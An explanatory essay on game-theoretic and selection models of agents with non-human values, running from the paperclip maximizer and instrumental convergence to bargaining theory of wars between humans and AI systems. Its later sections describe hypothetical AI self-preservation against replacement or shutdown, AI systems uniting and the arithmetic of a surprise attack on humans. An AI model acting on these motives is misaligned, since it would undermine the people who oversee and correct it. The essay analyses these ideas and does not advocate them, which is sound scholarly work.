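# Modelling agents with different values: how they would fare in conflict and under selection, and whether to study them

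## What is assumed when we imagine an agent with other values

Modelling agents with different values means imagining an agent that wants something other than what people want, and working out how it would fare against rivals or over many generations. Game theorists, evolutionary economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers all do this. They mostly use game theory to relate an agent's goals to what it stands to win or lose in a conflict, and selection models to work out how a population's current goals affect which goals will be common later.

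The best-known agent of this kind is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, his word for an intellect far better than the best human brains in almost every field. The machine turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to change its goal. Accounts differ on who thought of the example first. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) credits Bostrom, while *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, credits a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

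Bostrom used the paperclip example to correct a habit of picturing dangerous machines as hostile. Chen reports his view that the danger may come from a powerful agent that bears nobody ill will and has no common sense. Bostrom told the interviewer in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) that he could have picked almost any goal for the example. According to the LessWrong editors, paperclips suited the purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike cancer cures or victories in war, stir no feelings. Many readers took the example to be about a machine that somebody had ordered to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since stated that he had another failure in mind, in which the designers aim at one goal and the machine's internal processes settle on a different one that looks arbitrary to humans.

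### Goals, beliefs, actions and resources

A value-seeking agent is any system whose behaviour an analyst can usefully predict by assuming that it tries to bring about what it values. To make the prediction, the analyst has to specify the agent's final goals (what it wants for its own sake), its beliefs, the actions open to it, and the resources that limit those actions.

Analysts usually write the final goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For his own version of the agent Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Beliefs enter as probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes s, of the probability of s given a times the utility of s:

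EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can run its old machine, which yields 100 clips for certain, or a new one, which yields 400 clips if it works and none if it breaks. (All clips last equally long.) If the agent gives the new machine a 30% chance of working, it expects 120 clips and switches. At 20% it expects 80 and stays with the old machine. The goal is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees two agents behave differently cannot conclude that they want different things.

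*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of AI systems' choices, cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that two utility functions represent the same preferences when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Multiplying all of the paperclip maximizer's utilities by a thousand therefore leaves its predicted conduct unchanged, so within the model it is meaningless to claim that the machine wants paperclips more strongly than a parent wants a child to live. The numbers do capture the agent's attitude to risk. For example, an agent with utility linear in paperclips is indifferent between a million clips for certain and a fair coin toss for two million or nothing.

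What an agent wants, what it materially gains, and how fast its type spreads are three different things, though readers of this literature often confuse them. An agent's material payoff is the resources or offspring it obtains, whatever it happens to want. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent, or a set of values, gains copies or resources relative to others. Suppose three agents each acquire 100 tonnes of steel. A clip-maker turns all of it into paperclips. A breeder uses 50 tonnes for paperclips and 50 for a working copy of itself. A conservationist, which wanted the ore left in the ground, receives the steel without choosing to. All three have the same material payoff, but the conservationist is worse off than before by its own values, and only the breeder has raised its fitness.

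The word "payoff" means utility in ordinary game theory but a change in fitness in evolutionary game theory, so the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses the example of the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource of value V. In biology, V is an increase in Darwinian fitness, and anyone who applies the game to a culture has to give V another meaning.

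### What goals alone allow an analyst to infer

Two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) underlie much of the later work. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and the thesis depends on this narrow definition. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because his thesis requires only that the man could still plan superbly. The thesis would hold even if there were moral facts that move every fully rational agent to act on them, since a system could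 be excellent at finding means while lacking whatever else full rationality requires.

He adds some weak constraints. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. Bostrom does believe that a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but this is a claim about engineering that orthogonality does not support.

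An analyst can therefore imagine a highly capable agent with a very strange goal without contradiction, and cannot infer from an agent's intelligence that it is kind. The thesis gives no estimate of how many agents with a given goal will ever exist.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis lets an observer partly predict an agent's behaviour, even if the observer may know little about its final goals. It holds that several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal concerns the future has a reason to survive if it could act on that goal later, even if it puts no value on survival itself.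 Resources are also useful to agents with unrelated goals. A paperclip maximizer and a machine that computes the digits of pi can both use energy.

Each of the five instrumental reasons has exceptions. Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent would gain by altering its own final goals, for example to make a promise credible. Intelligence takes time and processing power, so an agent may want less of it; the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a suitable rock. An agent without an efficient way to gather and use resources may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything within reach may have nowhere to expand. More generally, Bostrom writes that powerful rivals complicate these instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Even where the reasons apply, a superintelligent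 agent's specific actions remain unpredictable, because it may pursue its goals in ways that no human has thought of.

An analyst can therefore infer from the paperclip goal alone that the machine has a reason to want steel, energy and time. Whether it will trade for them, steal them, threaten their owner or wait depends on what it believes about the owner's strength and what the owner believes about the machine.

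### How selection changes a population

Selection models start from different types of agent in a population and need no account of how any of them reasons. The standard version is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. Let a share p of a large population be of type A, and the rest of type B. Write W(A) and W(B) for the average fitness of each type and W for the average of the whole population. In the next generation the shares are:

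- type A: p × W(A) / W
- type B: (1 − p) × W(B) / W

If we divide the upper line by the lower, W cancels, and we find that the odds of A against B are multiplied by W(A)/W(B) in every generation. When the changes are small, a modeller can treat time as continuous and write dp/dt = p × (W(A) − W) / W, so a type's share grows as long as its fitness exceeds the average.

Suppose that type A leaves 1% more copies per generation than type B, and that A starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. A therefore reaches half the population after n generations, where 1.01ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462. A's share rises slowly at first, reaching 2.7% after 100 generations. It reaches 35% after 400 generations and 99% after about 924. Growing from 1% to half the population takes about 48 generations with a 10% advantage,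 and about 4,600 with a 0.1% advantage.

The rule contains no utility function, so what the members of type A want matters only by affecting what they do, and therefore W(A). The copies also don't have to be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes cultural evolution, meaning changes in beliefs and norms, under the same theory.

A constant 1% advantage is a simplification, since fitness often depends on who else is present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, defectors always have above-average fitness, so cooperators die out and everyone left does worse than cooperators did among themselves. Selection therefore favours whatever does better than its competitors, which need not raise the average. The outcome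 also depends on who meets whom. Nowak and May placed players on a grid where each interacted only with adjacent players. With a payoff of 1.2 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, cooperators and defectors persisted side by side. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 2.8, defectors took over.

### Whether real minds have goals to model

The main objection to these assumptions is that real minds may not have stable goals or maximize anything. A utility function presupposes consistent preferences over every possible gamble among outcomes. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental subjects commonly fail to rank even three options consistently, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bostrom concedes that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal, and his argument that agents will protect their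 goals covers only those with a definite goal structure.

Evidence conflicts on whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), examined how models choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer cyclic preferences, and a fitted utility function predicted their choices better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), reply that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and they put some of the same statements to a harder test. They used seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from weakest to strongest in the feature that makes the statement worth choosing, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose each version at least as often as any weaker one. GPT-5.4 did so in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The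 smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it.

These scores are poor for a maximizer but far better than chance. A single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and seven different numbers in random order would rise all the way only once in 5,040 tries. Ties count as passes, which makes the test easier. Language models wrote the seven versions and checked their order, with some human review, so some failures may come from disagreement about what counts as "more".

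*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. It divides a model's error into squared bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts, and defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

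That forecast goes some way beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 6 to 2 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 40% to 60% even though the model has become steadier. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, also date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger systems have appeared since.

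Defenders of the method answer that it only requires agents to pursue their goals approximately. Yudkowsky makes this point about the paperclip maximizer, which may have limited ability so long as it prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. For many purposes this is enough. Over a thousand separate choices of equal weight, an agent that picks the better of two options only 60% of the time will almost certainly get more of what it wants than one that chooses at random. Inconsistency need not ruin an agent either. Someone with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but Bostrom observes that an agent who expects to meet no such bookmaker, or who never bets, has little reason to make its beliefs coherent.

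The answer is weaker when a prediction depends on a single choice. If a threat works only if the other side gives way on one occasion, a threatener who knows that it gives way 60% of the time is still close to guessing. The answer doesn't help at all with conclusions that require exact maximization. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it has made 32, provided that checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. An agent that treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of error as zero would stop.

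Long-run selection is just as sensitive to small departures from the ideal. If each copy of type A, with its 1% advantage, has a 1% chance of losing A's values and turning into type B, then A's growth factor is 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, times B's, even before counting the copies B gains from A. This cancels A's advantage, so its share never rises above the initial 1%.

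## When agents with different goals fight and when they settle

### The True Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually told as a story about two arrested criminals, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other. In one version, both face a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two years to the accomplice's. Readers have to pretend that the prisoners care nothing for each other, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people cannot really do this. The pretence matters because a prisoner who minds the accomplice's years more than half as much as his own does better by staying silent, and so faces no dilemma.

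Yudkowsky's replacement, the True Prisoner's Dilemma, removes the sympathy by changing the opponent. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which can also turn the substance into paperclips. Just before the connection between the dimensions collapses, each side has one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but seizing destroys some of the substance. The two sides have never met and will not meet again. The machine feels neither pleasure nor pain and cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot bribe or threaten it with paperclips in ours.

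| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Most people would rather save three billion lives and leave the machine with nothing than give up a billion lives so that it can have two paperclips. They therefore actually have the preferences that they only had to imagine in the prison story. The game has the same structure even if trading a billion lives for two paperclips seems outrageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so it doesn't require a common scale for lives and paperclips. The players don't have to be selfish either. Agents who rationally pursue any goals, including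 saving strangers, can all end up with less of what they want.

The case for defecting is that it saves another billion people whatever the machine does: three billion instead of two if the machine cooperates, and one billion instead of none if it defects. Defecting likewise gains the machine one more paperclip whatever the humans do. Both therefore defect and end up with one billion lives and one paperclip, when they could have had two billion lives and two paperclips by cooperating.

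The case for cooperating depends on a link between the two players' decisions. If both reason in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so the humans save two billion lives by cooperating and one billion by defecting. Cooperating can still be better if the link is weaker. Let q be the probability that the machine makes the same choice as the humans, whichever choice they make. Cooperating then saves an average of 2q billion lives, and defecting saves q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q billion, so cooperating is better if q is above 75%.

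Defenders of defection reply that the humans' choice does not cause the machine's. Once the machine has decided, defecting saves a billion more people than cooperating, however similar the two players are. They can also question why anyone should put q above 75% for an alien machine humans have never dealt with, so someone who accepts the calculation in principle could still defect.

### Why different goals are not enough to cause a war

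The players in this game cannot make offers or divide the substance as they please, but most rivals can. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why such rivals would ever fight if war harms both sides and they could instead agree to the result they expect from it.

Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, measured against the value each puts on the whole prize. A expects p − a from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war for every share x that satisfies

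p − a < x < p + b

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the sum of A's and B's losses from fighting. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A wins with a probability of 0.6, and each side's losses are 0.1. A then expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

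The model does not describe what A and B want the prize for. A paperclip maximizer and a city may both want a steelworks, but that does not explain why they would fight over it, because they have the same conflict of interest in disputes that they settle. An expected net gain from fighting does not explain it either, because both sides may gain more by settling. In the example, A expects a net gain of 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, but a share of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would give each of them 0.1 more.

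Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. The prize must be divisible. The agents must also not be risk-seeking, and an agent with a strange goal could be. Suppose two agents value a share x of the prize at x², so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole. If each has an even chance of winning and loses 0.1 by fighting, each expects 0.4 from a war and will accept no less than the square root of 0.4, or about 63% of the prize, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. But his judgement is about people who rose to lead states, and it is little evidence about what preferences a designed agent would have.

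### Private information

Suppose now that B knows its own cost of fighting and A does not. A still wins with a probability of 0.6 and has a cost of 0.1, but it thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. A tough B, whose cost is 0.05, will let A have up to 0.65. A weak B, whose cost is 0.3, will let it have up to 0.9. A can demand 0.65 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 0.9, the weak B gives in and the tough B fights, so A expects

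0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

A does better with the larger demand, which leads to war half the time. A would keep demanding 0.9 as long as it thought B was less than 62.5% likely to be tough.

A can't find out whether B is tough by asking, because if A demanded less from a B that claimed to be tough, a weak B would claim it too. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

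A state's words are more believable when it backs them with an action that a weak side would not want to copy, such as mobilising an army. Fearon points out that many of these actions work as signals because they create a real risk of war. Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew from good intelligence and its own military reforms that it was much stronger than the Russians supposed. Announcing this would have convinced nobody, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

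Both sides may also be too confident. If two states contest $100, a war costs each of them $20, and each is certain of winning, neither will accept less than $80. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders could disagree like this only if they had different information, and that an opponent's refusal to back down should then make a leader less confident of victory. He knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, so he suspected that ordinary limits on reasoning cause more of these disagreements than secret knowledge about military strength does.

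*War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example with A and B, A makes the same demand in either case, and whether war follows depends on which B it faces.

### Shifting power and first strikes

War can also occur when both sides have full information. No court can enforce an agreement in international politics, and one side may be unable to commit, meaning to bind its future actions in a way that others can see and that changes what they do.

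Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. D would win a war this year with probability 0.8 and a war next year with probability 0.3. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. Each year R proposes a division, and D accepts it or fights.

- If D attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
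- If D waits, it gets at most 1 this year and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 next year, or 1.2 in total.

D gets only 0.2 next year because R will then have no reason to offer more than D could expect from fighting. D is therefore better off attacking now, even if R offers it this year's entire prize. Both would prefer some peaceful divisions to war. If D received 0.8 in both years, for example, it would have 1.6, and R would have 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from the war. But D knows that R would take 0.8 for itself next year.

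Fearon stresses that D attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once R is stronger, not because it fears being attacked. D has not misread R's intentions, and R need not be unusually greedy. R would gain if it could hold back its own growth. If D's chance of winning next year were 0.6 instead of 0.3, waiting would be as good for D as attacking, and R would receive 0.5 next year. Under the old European practice of "compensation", states that gained territory let their rivals make gains too, and Fearon interprets this as a way to remove the motive for such attacks.

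A concession can create the same problem when it gives the other side a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

The advantage of striking first may be so large that no peace can last. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A needs a share of at least 0.65 to give up a surprise attack. B expects 0.4 from its own surprise attack, so it will leave A no more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, though both would be better off if a third party could stop either of them from attacking. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would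 most like to shoot the other in the back. He thinks first-strike advantages rarely remove every possible agreement. More often they narrow the range of agreements, which makes secrecy and shifts in power more likely to cause a war.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. Suppose A and B both want a throne. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the throne's value by fighting. Both would accept a division only if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of that value, but A can have only all of the throne or none of it.

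They could instead draw lots, with A having a 0.6 probability of winning the throne. A would then expect 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars between families by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Rivals can also take turns, or one can pay the other in money or land. Fearon therefore doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, and he attributes much of the difficulty in dividing them to domestic politics. When France and Prussia disputed who would be king of Spain, probably no one considered having the candidates alternate each year.

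A lottery gives the loser a reason to break the agreement. If A loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word but would still expect 0.5 from a war. Powell (2006) concludes that analysts should treat indivisible stakes as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation of war.

Fearon's model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005) lists the costs of peace among the conditions that can lead fully rational actors to fight. For example, if A and B had to spend more than 0.2 in total on weapons to deter each other, and a war would end the need for that spending, no peaceful division would leave both better off than a war that costs 0.2 in total.

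### Would more capable agents always settle?

Sufficiently intelligent agents might get around these obstacles by disclosing what they know, merging their goals or splitting whatever they were fighting over. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, examines whether AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human abilities or better) would do so. It defines conflict as costly when there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. Apart from a few implausible cases, it attributes costly conflict between agents that maximize expected utility to private information, an inability to commit, or a failure to coordinate.

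Disclosure works if agents can prove what they claim. If B could prove its cost of fighting, it would do so when it was tough, so A would treat silence as a sign of weakness. A could then demand 0.65 from a tough B and 0.9 from a weak one without a war. Clifton accepts that the mere possibility of proof sometimes leads every agent to reveal everything.

In the example, however, a tough B gains nothing from the proof. B expects 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from a war and gets the same 0.35 when A takes 0.65. Only A benefits, as its expected share rises from 0.70 to 0.775. If the proof would also reveal a secret weapon, B does better to withhold it and fight. A could promise to demand only 0.6 from any B that proves it is tough, which would make both better off than without disclosure. But once A has seen the proof, it gains by demanding 0.65 after all, so the information problem has become a commitment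 problem.

Clifton suggests that agents could disclose information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. AI systems might also copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient outcome available, though they may not coordinate on it.

Merging goals is a more drastic way to commit. In what Clifton calls a "value handshake", two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Suppose D and R from the two-year example did this and designed the successor to spend 80% of both prizes on D's goals and 20% on R's. D would get 1.6 and R 0.4, which is better for each than the war, and R would never have the chance to renegotiate from a stronger position. The goals need not be similar, since one machine can make paperclips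 with some of its steel and build hospitals with the rest. But each side has to check the successor's actual goals and make sure the other has not secretly kept an army outside the merger. The merger also requires that neither side can gain by attacking while they build the successor.

All these solutions require particular abilities, such as reading another agent's inner workings or designing a successor, and agents may become able to start a destructive war well before they have them. Building a more transparent system may take so long that whoever tries it falls behind. Even very advanced civilizations might be unable to prove how willing they are to fight, if the only way to find out were to run enormous simulations of them. Partial progress could also do harm. For example, an agent that becomes slightly better at committing itself may commit to carrying out more threats.

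Commitment does not solve the coordination problem, and can even cause it. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 0.2, so that each expects 0.3 from fighting. Each binds itself to demand either 0.65 or 0.35 before it knows what the other has done. If one demands 0.65 and the other 0.35, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 0.35, they split the remaining 0.3 equally and get 0.5 each. If both demand 0.65, they fight. An agent that thinks the other is equally likely to make either demand expects 0.475 from demanding 0.65 and 0.425 from demanding 0.35. Two agents that reason this way will both bind themselves to 0.65 and go to war.

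The more credible these commitments are, the harder it is to escape the result. Clifton suggests that agents could soften their commitments by adding a provision to bargain again if their demands turn out to be incompatible. This might help a good deal, but agents would have to adopt the provision before making the dangerous commitments.

Rational agents would therefore not always settle. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, rationality alone does not lead the players to cooperate, even though both would be better off if they did. Agents would have little reason to fight if they could prove anything about themselves, commit to anything and agree on how to bargain, but even an extremely intelligent agent may be unable to verify its rival's claims or enforce a treaty.

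Some conflicts may also harm humans without leaving the agents that fight them worse off. An agent may value harming its rival as an end in itself, or prefer punishing the rival forever to accepting any settlement but its favourite. Clifton thinks such preferences are quite unlikely in pure form, but milder versions narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more dangerous. The range also leaves out losses to anyone outside the dispute. If two machines that value only ore fought a war that levelled cities but destroyed hardly any ore, a and b would be close to zero. A small misjudgement could then easily start the war, however terrible it was for the people living there.

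### War between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The argument excludes much weaker systems, because they pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones, because a fight with them would be too one-sided for a theory of war to apply. Goldstein thinks war with the systems in between is fairly likely because several of the usual causes of peace may be missing.

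The two sides may disagree about who would win. Rival states can study past wars and count each other's weapons, but there is no record of wars between humans and AI systems, and nobody knows how to turn an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Goldstein concedes that both sides might be equally unsure who would win, in which case they wouldn't disagree. But he expects AI systems and humans to analyse evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that machines will always be docile, and to put their own chance of winning at 100%.

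Power may also shift very quickly. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Humans would then be in D's position. Goldstein adds that the most obvious things to bargain over, like the Finnish islands, would themselves shift power. AI systems would become stronger if they won a limited right to improve themselves and weaker if they accepted an off-switch.

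His third concern is what happens once a war has begun. Each side can fight a limited war or a total one:

| | Other side fights total war | Other side fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 each | 0.3 for oneself, 0 for the other |
| Limited war | 0 for oneself, 0.3 for the other | 0.4 each |

Restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on restraint through focal points, which are limits that each expects the other to notice and respect, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they apply to both sides, but an AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory for us to spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

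One objection is that "humanity" and "AI" are not two armies with two governments. Goldstein replies that AI systems could pool money, vote online and gradually build up joint protection, and that war does not require a government on both sides, since most wars today are civil wars. His reply shows that AI systems could act together, but gives no reason to expect them to side with each other against every human group. Two AI systems with unrelated goals have no more in common with each other than either has with us. Goldstein recommends making it harder for AI systems to unite by giving them different architectures and tying them to existing countries.

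Humans can also test an AI system thousands of times before it has any power, and can copy it and examine the copy. No state has had this advantage over a rival. It could greatly reduce the problem of private information if people learned to interpret what they found. At present they often can't, and a system may behave differently outside the test.

To prevent a war, Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making AI systems more like people, which could include giving them a physical territory. Slower growth directly addresses the problem of shifting power, as the two-year example suggests, if someone can enforce the limits. Territory is riskier because, although a border would give both sides a clear focal point, land with power stations and factories would also make the AI systems stronger.

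### Trade and private-law rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a solution in the law. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives humans further reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means trying to disable or destroy the other side. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that humans and AI systems "will be trapped" in this dilemma by default. They added "likely" in the 2026 version.

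Salib and Goldstein argue that punishing AI systems that misbehave would not help much, because a system that already expects humans to switch it off has little more to lose. They also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would help. Such a right benefits one side roughly as much as it disadvantages the other, so AI systems could not trust humans to keep respecting it. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can.

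A contract in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small exchanges. For example, humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange makes both sides a little richer, and the prospect of billions more gives both a reason to keep the peace. The rights would then be more credible, because humans would lose the benefits of trade if they took those rights away.

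Salib and Goldstein dispute the objection that human labour will be worthless to advanced AI systems. They argue that people may stay better at some tasks for longer than many expect, and that even if they do not, trade can still benefit both sides through comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 100 units of research or 10 inspections, while a person can do one unit of research or one inspection. To do an inspection, the AI system gives up 10 units of research, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system does five units of research for the person in exchange for each inspection, both gain.

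The example shows that trading with people can be better for the AI system than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than conquering them. Suppose that each side's resources yield 50 a year without trade. A surprise attack has a 0.9 chance of success, and the winner gets both sides' resources, which then yield 90 a year because the fighting permanently destroys the other 10. The attacker expects 0.9 × 90 = 81 a year, so peace is better only if trade adds more than 31 a year, or 62%, to each side's income. If an attack had only an even chance of success, it would be worth 45 a year, and the two sides would stay at peace even without trade.

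Gains from trade also discourage an attack only if destroying the other side would end them. If an AI system could soon do the inspections itself, or replace people with machines that used the same land and electricity more productively, it would gain less from trading with people, but their resources would be as valuable as before. Repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation because each side can punish the other for cheating, but a side destroyed by the first betrayal cannot punish anyone, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Salib and Goldstein's argument holds only if the future benefits of trade outweigh the temptation to strike first, which depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured.

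Property rights could also make AI systems more powerful, which might tempt people to attack early or let AI systems attack later. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal is "not a panacea" and that war could still start in many ways. They see the rights as a basis for imposing legal duties on AI systems, since fines and lawsuits can influence an agent only if it has something to lose. *Beyond Control*, which supports the proposal, argues that relying only on guardrails and duties may be dangerously unstable.

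A company that controls its AI system can currently get the cancer cure without paying the system for it. The company will have a selfish reason to trade only when controlling the system by force becomes expensive or uncertain, and by then the system may be strong enough to demand more than a contract.

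## How an agent's goals change what it can win in bargaining

### Preferences that pay because others can see them

Fearon's model leaves out why the rivals want the prize. Their reasons matter once each side knows what the other wants, because an agent can sometimes get more resources by wanting something other than resources. Schelling argued this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Frank proposed that emotions such as anger can benefit people materially by making them do things that a purely selfish person would not bother to do.

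Suppose two agents have ten units to divide. One, the proposer, makes a single offer in whole units, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about how many units it gets will accept one, so a proposer that knows this offers one and keeps nine. Now suppose the responder hates unfairness so much that it would rather have nothing than take less than four. A proposer that knows this offers four, because six units are better than none. This responder gets four times as many units as the first, although it cares less about how many it gets.

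A selfish responder could announce that it will reject anything below four units, but the proposer would have no reason to believe it, because the responder would lose three units by rejecting an offer of three. The proud responder would prefer to reject that offer, so its preference works as a commitment.

This advantage disappears if the proposer cannot tell proud responders from selfish ones. An offer of four earns the proposer six for certain, while an offer of one earns nine from a selfish responder and nothing from a proud one. The proposer therefore offers one if it thinks that fewer than a third of responders are proud. Proud responders reject this and get nothing, while selfish ones accept and get one. If the proposer thinks that more than a third are proud, it offers everyone four, and selfish responders do as well as proud ones.

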